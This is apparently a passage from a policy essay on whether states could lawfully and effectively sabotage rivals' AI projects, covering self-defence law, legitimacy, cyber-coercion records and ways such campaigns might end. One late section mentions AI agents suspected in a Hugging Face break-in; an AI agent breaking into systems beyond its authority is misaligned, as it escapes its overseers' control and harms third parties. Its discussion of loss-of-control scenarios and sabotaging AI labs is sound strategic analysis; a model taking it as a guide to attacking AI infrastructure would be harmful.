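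The ICJ (2003) rejected the American claim of self-defence. The United States had to prove that Iran fired the missile, but its evidence included unclear satellite pictures and a witness who had only seen a missile pass overhead. The Court then assumed that Iran was responsible for all the incidents and still found that they did not amount to an armed attack, "even taken cumulatively". One of the ships that hit a mine wasn't flying the American flag, and nobody had shown that Iran laid the mines specifically to hit American vessels.

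*Congo v. Uganda* raised a different difficulty, which was who was responsible for the attacks. After rebels attacked it from Congo, Uganda sent troops to take airfields and towns deep inside the country and claimed self-defence. The ICJ (2005) observed that Congo wasn't responsible for the rebels' attacks, even if they were counted together. By sixteen votes to one, it found that Uganda had broken the rules against force and intervention.

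France supports the doctrine and points out that *Oil Platforms* didn't rule it out, according to Opinio Juris' *France’s Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019). The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by an international group of legal experts, also accepts it for cyberattacks. The attacks must be related, come from one attacker or several acting together, and be grave enough in their combined scale and effects.

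A sabotage campaign against one AI project would easily meet the first two conditions, since a single state would be attacking the same target for the same reason. It is less certain that the campaign would be grave enough, because the victim might lose two years of progress and billions of dollars' worth of computing but probably no lives. The victim would also have trouble proving who was responsible. If it could trace only 5% of the attacks, it could attribute about two out of 35 to the culprit, unless shared tools linked the others to those two. France says a government may publicly blame another without releasing its evidence, but *Oil Platforms* shows that a government that responds with force may later have to prove its case.

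Governments have been cautious about using the doctrine for cyberattacks. France noted in 2019 that no state had called a cyberattack on itself an armed attack. In *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, Paul Ducheine of NATO's Defence College imagines how that might change. On one day in 2031, malware disables phone payments across Europe, ransomware stops the trains and sabotage cuts the power in Stockholm. Each attack alone would probably fall short of an armed attack, but NATO counts them together, even though they involve several victims and several attackers, and declares a right to collective self-defence.

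If governments reasoned this way about AI, an attacker couldn't stay below the threshold by spreading its attacks among several countries' labs or using a different group of hackers each time. But Ducheine's scenario includes deaths and riots, which makes it much easier to place above the threshold than a stalled training run. An attacker sabotaging AI development wouldn't know whether its tenth attack, its thirtieth or none at all would cross the threshold.

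### How the attacker could justify itself

Self-defence would be the most useful justification, because it permits force without the Security Council's approval. But building an AI system isn't an armed attack, and Corn and Jensen consider China's AI development extremely unlikely to count as an imminent one. France accepts self-defence before an attack only in exceptional circumstances, when the attack is coming "in an imminent and certain manner". It rejects preventive self-defence, the use of force against a more distant danger. Hendrycks and colleagues call what they have in mind "preventive sabotage". France's objection wouldn't apply to sabotage that isn't forcible, but it would apply to a state that destroyed chips to stop a rival from finishing a system it might one day misuse.

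Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts took a looser view of imminence. They would let a state act in its last window of opportunity, once the other side is clearly committed to attacking. This view helps a saboteur that thinks no defence will work against superintelligence, although the saboteur would still need evidence that its rival meant to attack. The view also supports a single attack better than a series of 35. A saboteur that said in January that its window was about to close would have to explain why the window was still open in December. It could reply that its own attacks had kept the window open, but outsiders couldn't easily check this.

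The Charter also requires a state to report its self-defence to the Security Council immediately, and France adds that the action must stop once it has repelled the attack. A covert campaign with no planned end fails both requirements.

Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a state may take, without using force, in response to another state's earlier wrong. They must aim to make the wrongdoer meet its obligations, and they must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Developing AI usually breaks no obligation, so a saboteur would have no grounds for countermeasures unless its rival had already wronged it, for example by sabotaging the saboteur's own labs. If it attacks without such grounds, the victim gains the right to take countermeasures, and the saboteur can't treat a lawful response as a new wrong that justifies another attack. But when both sides act in secret, each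 may sincerely believe that the other started it.

Repeated sabotage is easiest to justify as a countermeasure when it responds to a continuing violation of international law. If China and the United States had a treaty that banned training runs above a certain size, and one of them ignored it, the other could keep interfering, without using force, until the violation ended. They have no such treaty, so a state that wants this justification has to negotiate the limits before it begins any sabotage.

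Necessity excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of this defence for abandoning a dam project on the Danube. The Court held that fear of a possible peril isn't enough, but it allowed that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Someone convinced that superintelligence would escape human control might rely on that, but experts disagree too much for anyone to call that outcome certain.

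A state also can't plead necessity if it helped to create the peril, which rules out most states that are racing to build the same technology. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, and a rival that sees AI as vital to its security would say that stopping its project does so. The plea weakens over time. In the first week a saboteur might credibly say it had no time for anything else, but after a year it has had time to negotiate, go to the Security Council or slow down its own project.

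A company acting for itself cannot use any of these defences, and each attack would break ordinary computer-misuse laws, such as the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A government cannot escape responsibility by hiring a company. France holds states responsible for the hackers they use, and it wants to ban companies from carrying out offensive cyber operations for themselves or other private clients.

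### Legitimacy

An act can be lawful but not legitimate, or the reverse. Legitimacy depends on whether the people affected, and those whose help the actor needs, accept its right to act. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's approval, and an independent commission later called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". The carefully limited sabotage that Corn and Jensen describe could break no legal rule and still outrage much of the world.

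The attacks lack the consent of the target and of the businesses and hospitals in other countries that may rely on its models, which clearly weakens their legitimacy. Accountability is a problem even in a democracy. An American president has to approve a covert action in writing and inform the intelligence committees of Congress, but one approval can cover a programme that lasts for years. The few legislators who were told about the first attack may never get to reconsider before later ones.

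Allies have legal reasons not to help with the attacks. France holds that only the state that was wronged may take countermeasures, so its allies can't join in. France also says states must not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. An ally whose servers carried the first attack could truthfully say it didn't know, but by the fifth it would probably have to stop the attacker or become complicit.

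### Does planning to use force do harm by itself?

Critch, who favours pivotal processes, argued in 2022 that AI developers hoping to carry out a pivotal act do harm merely by planning to shut down their competitors by force. The methods he listed included hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data.

Critch expects such a plan to make other institutions unwilling to cooperate with the developer. As the organisation grew, some new staff would question the plan, and their colleagues might suspect them of disloyalty. People who gained a powerful weapon would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Competitors would also learn of the plan as staff changed jobs, fear for their property or even their physical safety, and race harder.

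Critch wants humanity to be able to disable hardware in an emergency, as his AI immune system would, even if the hardware belongs to a country that is building AGI unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers preparing to do this themselves. They could instead win support for regulation by showing influential outsiders what their systems can do.

So his argument doesn't rule out action by one government or several together. But a government that backs its own national AI project is a competitor as well as an enforcer, and its rivals would have much the same reason to be afraid. It would also need engineers and spies willing to keep attacking civilian researchers for years.

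Some of Critch's critics replied that regulation was even less likely to work. They said governments had failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though its risks are easier to understand than AI's and there is far less money in it. One argued that Critch needed to show that acting together was more likely to prevent extinction, and had only listed the drawbacks of acting alone. This critic thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, which would outweigh any harm the intention caused. Another suggested, as a compromise, that nobody should seek the power to carry out such an act, but that a well-meaning group that found itself with that power should use it.

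The critics have a point, since distrust is much less bad than extinction, but they assume that the act works. Another participant asked what a developer would do after destroying everyone's AI chips, when every government would regard it as an enemy and could rebuild the factories in a more hostile world. Sabotage that delays a rival by three weeks has the same problem on a smaller scale. It provokes the fear and racing that Critch describes, and the danger returns within a month. The attacker then has to attack again, which gives everyone more evidence of its intentions.

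### Coercion or self-defence?

The same disagreement exists between states. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's RAND critique calls the threat to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They see the bid for total dominance as the unilateral and coercive act, which other states could even consider an act of war.

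Sabotage can be both coercive and self-defence, because "coercive" describes how a state gets its way and "self-defence" is a justification for doing so. A man who twists a mugger's arm to make him drop a knife is coercing him in self-defence. The justification depends on whether the rival poses a comparable threat, and the law generally doesn't recognise one until an armed attack is at least imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore making a moral and political case, and they expect norms to change to support it.

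Hendrycks and Khoja's case for sabotage is persuasive if a government has announced that it will use superintelligence to rule everyone else. It is much weaker against a company that says it wants to cure diseases and sell software. They observe that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, which is the activity they want to deter. If that plan is enough to justify sabotage, most of the world's leading labs are legitimate targets, probably including some in the attacker's own country.

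Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest a test of the rival's intentions. If the rival hardens its AI project against attack while refusing transparency and negotiation, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence and could justifiably consider further steps. This might be a fair test before any sabotage. After an attack, however, even a peaceful lab would strengthen its defences, and its government would be reluctant to show the attacker around, so the first attack can produce the behaviour that seems to justify a second.

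Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, which is almost the opposite of MAIM. He concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and sees the pledges as a base for further steps. A pledge would also give outsiders a clear standard for judging an attack. But compliance would be hard to verify, because a state could sign and continue its sabotage in secret.

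### Secrecy and habit

Secrecy protects an attacker's reputation, but it probably won't last through a long campaign. When it fails, the public learns about all the known attacks and every denial at once. France was exposed after a single operation. In July 1985 its agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship belonging to the environmental group Greenpeace, in a New Zealand harbour and killed a photographer. The French government denied responsibility but had to admit it two months later, and its defence minister resigned.

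Suspicion of sabotage can damage relations between states long before anyone has proof. In 1916, while the United States was still neutral, German agents blew up a munitions depot at Black Tom in New York harbour as part of a sabotage campaign to keep American supplies from reaching the Allies. The depot was private, which gives Barnett and Scher at least one precedent for a state sabotaging private companies. A claims commission didn't formally hold Germany responsible until 1939. But President Wilson had already complained of German spies and "criminal intrigues" when he asked Congress to declare war in 1917, though submarine attacks on shipping mattered far more to his decision.

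Stuxnet is the best evidence that a state can be exposed as a saboteur and suffer little for it. Many lawyers think the attack was an illegal use of force, yet Corn and Jensen found no state that had said so. But the Security Council had been demanding since 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, so few governments wanted to defend its program. By contrast, no Security Council resolution forbids training a large AI model, and many governments would see a sabotaged AI developer as an ordinary business.

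Repetition might also make sabotage more acceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Targeted killing is a closer parallel, because attitudes changed as states kept doing it. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel publicly condemned Israel's killings of suspected militants. Over the next two decades the United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes, and many of its allies said little about them.

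Governments might come to see AI sabotage the way they see spying, which they all expect but still punish when they catch someone. But secret attacks do little to change the law. Customary law develops when states behave consistently and accept the behaviour as lawful, and a government that denies its attacks is hardly claiming a right to make them. Growing support for sovereignty as a binding rule is also moving the law away from tolerating such attacks.

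The drone strikes mostly hit armed groups that couldn't respond in kind, which made it easier for the United States to get used to them. An AI power that made sabotage normal would also give its rivals a justification for sabotaging its own labs. If it was ahead in AI, it would have more to lose from such attacks than they would.

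## What would make the target stop, and how a campaign could end

An attacker that can't keep a rival's AI project down by force could still stop it by persuading the rival's government to give it up. The estimate of 35 attacks for a two-year halt assumes the rival resumes work after each one. If its government gave in after the fifth, the other 30 would be unnecessary.

### What compellence requires

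In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling explained why it is usually harder to compel than to deter. Someone who obeys a deterrent threat only has to refrain from acting, and he can pretend he never meant to act. Someone who is being compelled has to do something, usually by a deadline and while others watch him back down. He needs to know what the coercer wants, be able to do it, and believe that doing it will end the harm, because he has no reason to obey if he expects to suffer either way.

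Secrecy makes it harder to pressure the target into stopping. Suppose an American lab's largest training run fails, nobody claims responsibility, and the lab's managers assume the cause was a technical fault. They won't slow their AI development, because they don't know that anyone is demanding it.

Even if the managers suspect China, they have to guess what it wants. It might want them to cancel that run, stop using AI to do AI research or close a data centre, or it might want the American government to sell it more chips. According to Real Instituto Elcano's *Coercion and Cyberspace*, states often use cyber operations alongside military threats and sanctions in disputes that are already under way, so the attack could be about any of several grievances.

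The lab could cancel the training run, but it can't prove this to an attacker that won't identify itself. A government that denies making the attacks also can't promise to end them. If the attacks stopped, the lab might think its new defences had worked and start the run again.

An attacker can reveal itself to the target while staying hidden from the public. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the secrecy made the deal easier for him. A saboteur could likewise privately tell the rival's leaders which work it objects to and what would end the attacks, so that they could comply without looking weak. But the saboteur would be confessing to the government most able to retaliate. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, calls attribution an exaggerated problem. That seems right for coercion, because a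 demand usually points to whoever would benefit from it.

### What the attacker can afford to ask

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI development as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. Cyberattacks give the attacker even less leverage, because they slow the rival less than obeying a demand to halt would. A rival that loses three weeks in every twelve still works at 75% of its normal speed, while one that agrees to a complete halt makes no progress at all.

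A more modest demand could work. Suppose the attacker asks only that people supervise all AI research done by AI systems, and complying would slow the rival by 10%. The rival would do better to comply than to lose 25% to sabotage, provided it believed the attacks would end. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so that even a determined rival has a reason to choose safer ones.

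However, the risky methods may also be the fastest. If fully automated research doubled the rival's speed, the rival would still advance 50% faster with both automation and sabotage than with neither.

The attacker could add other harms, such as attacks on banks. Abecassis, in the MIRI essay, thinks MAIM would probably need threats of this kind, because a mere delay is unlikely to deter a state that believes it is competing for world dominance. He also considers such threats more likely to escalate. He suggests that a government might let its companies carry on for fear that any interference would spoil its own chance of winning.

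The attacker's own AI project affects whether its promises are believable. If China demanded an American halt while racing ahead itself, compliance would give China the lead, and Delaney expects that the United States would escalate in response. But he thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own development in return. That offer would reassure the United States more than a promise to stop hacking.

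### The record of cyber coercion

*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), by Erica Borghard (now Erica Lonergan) and Shawn Lonergan, compares cyber operations with the requirements of coercion: clear communication, enough harm to change the target's mind, credibility and reassurance. It concludes that cyber operations have limited value as an independent tool of coercion, but considers attrition, which wears the target down over time, one of the more promising strategies. A sabotage campaign against an AI project would be a form of attrition.

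A state that threatens a cyberattack also struggles to prove it can carry one out, because the target can fix any weakness the attacker reveals. The defence publication War on the Rocks lists this among the usual reasons for scepticism about cyber coercion, along with the limited harm cyberattacks do and their unpredictable effects. It adds that coercion of any kind routinely fails.

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness published the best-known count in their 2018 book *Cyber Strategy*. They examined 192 episodes between rival states and found that about eleven (5.7%) led to an observable concession, according to a review also titled *Cyber Strategy* (Newsome, 2018).

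A later count for the Cato Institute covers 272 cyber operations between 2000 and 2016. Again, only eleven (4%) appear to have produced even a temporary political concession. Most of the eleven were part of long American counterespionage efforts, usually against China or Russia. In all eleven, the attacker also used other pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats.

According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, the newest version of the data has 433 incidents, 167 more than the previous version, and the share with a concession has fallen from 4.5% to 2.8%. Both percentages work out to about twelve concessions, so the added incidents produced almost no new concessions.

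Newsome considers the low success rate misleading, because most cyber operations never try to change the target's behaviour. Spying, which seeks secrets rather than concessions, makes up 61% of incidents in the newest data, while attacks that seriously degrade the target's systems make up 10.7%, or about 46. But even if all twelve concessions had come from those 46 attacks, about three-quarters of the attacks would have won none.

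He also disagrees with how the book classifies some cases. In 2014 hackers whom the American government linked to North Korea broke into Sony Pictures and demanded that it cancel a comedy about assassinating Kim Jong-un. Distributors and Sony gave in, though Sony later released the film online. The book counts this as failed coercion. For someone planning to sabotage AI companies, it looks more like a success, since a private firm gave in to a clear demand it could easily meet. But the hackers had also threatened violence against cinemas, and Sony stood to lose only one film.

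Nobody knows how much repetition would improve the odds of a concession. If each attack had an independent 4% chance of winning one, 35 attacks would have a 76% chance of winning at least one. But if 4% of targets give in to the first attack and the rest never do, 35 attacks would still succeed only 4% of the time. A real campaign would probably fall between the two, since a government may tire of the attacks but also becomes more committed to resisting each time it publicly refuses.

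### The argument over red lines

A coercer usually needs a red line, a limit that the target can recognise and the coercer can monitor. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI has one. Owning a nuclear missile is clearly different from launching it, but AI improves in small steps. A developer can add a few more chips, or let AI do slightly more of the research, without taking any step big enough to justify an attack. This is known as salami slicing. For example, AI already speeds up Anthropic's research, and it would be hard to name the day that became dangerous.

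Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a state can credibly threaten an attack that may not work and may bring severe retaliation. They point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Abecassis agrees that MAIM lacks a usable red line. He argues in the MIRI essay that a line at fully automated research would come so late that rivals might have little time to respond. Drawing the line earlier, around particular abilities, is difficult because any progress in programming also helps AI research. Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will make rivals accept inspections, but the attacker needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making the most advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily,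 though the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence doesn't need an exact one. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't specified the threshold, and nobody has taken down the power grid to test it. Courts likewise apply vague legal terms such as "reasonable". States could start with a rough line and clarify it through regular talks. If talks failed, early attacks would show the rival that it had gone too far.

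Delaney also thinks gradual escalation can communicate a red line. He expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time for negotiation. He compares the uncertainty about where the line is to Russia's uncertainty about NATO's airspace. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot drones down.

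The power grid and the drones are better examples of deterrence than of compellence. Russia gives up almost nothing by staying well away from NATO's airspace, whereas an AI developer has to give up progress to stay well away from a vague line.

The target also learns nothing from escalation it doesn't notice. If hidden malware makes some chips fail, the lab will replace them. A visible attack shows that somebody is angry, but not why. The attacker could send an explanation with each attack, but it would give up its deniability. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a lab may hesitate to start a project it expects someone to sabotage, even if it never learns who. But the lab can't know which work the attacker wants stopped unless someone tells it.

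### What Delaney's 25% measures

Delaney describes the product of his three estimates (70%, 60% and 60%) as the probability that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, through cyberattacks or more violent means. His definitions allow a more detailed breakdown because his second claim already requires a delay of that length.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect the United States to disempower it | 30% |
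| China expects it, but doesn't delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States refuses to back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

In the 17% case, China's attacks delay the United States by at least six months but the United States continues, so China has to keep attacking or accept defeat. On Delaney's numbers, this is about two-thirds as likely as success. The probability of a delay of at least six months should therefore be 42%, not 25%, unless he meant the 25% to cover only the cases in which the United States backs down.

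The result is sensitive to small changes in his guesses. The product would be 39% if all three were ten percentage points higher, and 15% if they were ten points lower.

### Five ways a campaign could end

The best ending is an agreement that both sides can verify. It becomes more likely if both governments fear losing control of AI, if the attacker accepts the same limits as the target, and if each can check where the other's advanced chips are and what they are used for. Both countries would be safer, and so would everyone else if the limits covered enough of the world's AI developers.

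How much safer a joint slowdown would make AI development depends on what researchers do with the extra time. Delaney values one by multiplying the probability that it leads to a solution to alignment by the value of a future that the United States and China share. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause will therefore want an agreement much more than someone who expects alignment to be easy.

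The attacks could also end because the attacker has gained a secure lead. To gain one, it has to keep its own project moving while it holds the rival back, and retaliation makes that difficult. A secure lead would make the attacker's government safer from its rival and leave the rival much less safe. But if the attacker couldn't control the superintelligence it built, nobody would be safer, and the sabotage would only have changed which country lost control.

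If the attacker gained a secure lead, the target might not lose everything. Delaney notes that even a dominant state could suffer serious harm in trying to disempower its rival, for instance if some of the rival's nuclear weapons survived. But the target's leaders couldn't count on this, and would have reason to fight harder as the attacker pulled ahead.

If neither side gives in, the target may become too hard to reach. Wildeford and Delaney outline a strategy in which the United States would strengthen its AI projects against attack, threaten massive retaliation, and make it hard for China to judge how advanced American AI is. The target would be safer from sabotage, and its better security would help everyone by keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. But the attacker would face a rival that it could neither disrupt nor watch. It would have delayed the rival somewhat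 and made it divert some of its resources from research to defence, but it might still be less safe than if it had never attacked.

An attacker whose cyberattacks stop working may turn to physical force, as Iran's attackers did. It is most likely to do so if it thinks the rival is months away from superintelligence, or if the two countries are already at war. Delaney suggests that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting broke out over Taiwan. Destroying scarce chips could delay the rival much longer than interrupting a training run. If the rival then backed down, the world might get a long pause with fairly few deaths, but if the war became nuclear, millions could die.

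Delaney adds that people who prefer MAIM to an American race could build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But this might also make an attack more tempting.

Finally, the attacker might give up. It might run out of working methods, lose allies after being exposed, elect a new government, or decide that AI is advancing too gradually to be worth fighting over. The risk of war would fall, but the rival would continue its project with better defences and would hold a grievance. The rival might not notice that a secret campaign had ended, because the end would look the same as a gap between attacks. The attacker would therefore have to admit to the campaign to get any credit for stopping it.

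If the attacker never goes beyond cyberattacks, the most likely endings are probably that it gives up or that the target becomes too hard to reach. Neither requires the other side's consent, as an agreement would.

### Plans that don't rely on sabotage

Mazarr's proposed pledges not to pre-empt a rival's AI progress are part of a larger strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would also watch foreign AI programmes closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its AI industry and wider society to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards because it relies on each side's ability to strike first. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could still retaliate after a first strike, so neither gained by striking first.

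Resilient Equilibrium best suits a world where AI causes a series of separate dangers rather than one sudden shift in power. Mazarr expected incidents of misuse and loss of control to come first, and the break-in at Hugging Face fits that expectation. But the pledges remain weak without more trust, and he concedes that leaders might behave differently if they faced a single threshold beyond which lay strategic defeat.

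Parts of the strategy also conflict. China might mistake closer spying on its AI labs for preparation to sabotage them, and continued American investment would give China a reason to race. Resilience also has limits, because a well-prepared society could survive a serious cyberattack but perhaps not an uncontrolled superintelligence.

Frelinger and Mueller also take inspiration from the Cold War for their AGI Rideout strategy. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as they evolve. The goal is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to give leaders as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down. One practical advantage is that the United States could begin without China's agreement.

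AGI Rideout depends on finding countermeasures in time. If the first country to reach AGI could invent weapons faster than others could respond, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, resilience might not be enough. The strategy also does nothing to slow a reckless project, so it offers little to people who are mainly worried about loss of control. But neither AGI Rideout nor Resilient Equilibrium involves attacking a rival's labs, so a government could adopt either while it negotiated limits on AI.

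### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have at least agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House promised the next exchange by November, while the Chinese government promised it in November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

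The incident channel was still being set up two months later. In a speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as already established, but said the two countries were creating a channel for promptly warning each other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an 11 November report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two countries would settle the details within days. By late November, there was no clear public confirmation that the promised exchange had taken place.

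Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement wouldn't prevent sabotage, because humans could still order it.

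Earlier that week the United States had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Even a working channel would depend on what companies tell their governments. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal agency that tests AI has a budget of only $15 million a year. The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides AI oversight among several agencies.

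The channel could still prevent some false accusations, but only once a government knows what its own companies' systems have done, and finding out can take time. OpenAI took nine days to suspect its own agents of the Hugging Face break-in. A saboteur could also use the channel to lie.

### Could sabotage enforce an agreement?

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could help sustain an agreement. They argue that rivals that distrust each other won't accept a halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it. A treaty would also solve much of the problem with secret compellence, because a country that cheated would know what it had to do, and inspectors could confirm that it had done it. Even a three-week delay might then be useful, since other countries could use the time to agree on sanctions.

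But to sabotage a cheating rival at short notice, each country would need secret access to the other's data centres while the treaty was in force, and would have to renew it whenever the other fixed a weakness. A country that discovered this access might think the other was preparing to break the treaty rather than enforce it.

Countries might also suspect the inspectors, since anyone who can check what a data centre is doing learns something about how to disrupt it. In the 1990s American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Newspapers revealed this in 1999, badly damaging the inspectors' reputation for neutrality.

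Sabotage would be least likely to wreck a treaty if the treaty openly allowed it as a last resort, after inspectors had confirmed a violation and the country responsible had had time to correct it. Other penalties, such as cutting off chip supplies, should come first because they are easier to see and to reverse. A country that attacked on suspicion alone could easily destroy the agreement over an accident.

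Attacks during the negotiations would do even more harm, because the target would have to describe its data centres to the country attacking them. A saboteur that wants an agreement would do better to stop first and tell the other side how long it will wait. If its attacks had been setting the rival back three weeks in every twelve, a twelve-week truce would give up only three weeks of delay, which is a small loss for a real chance of a treaty.
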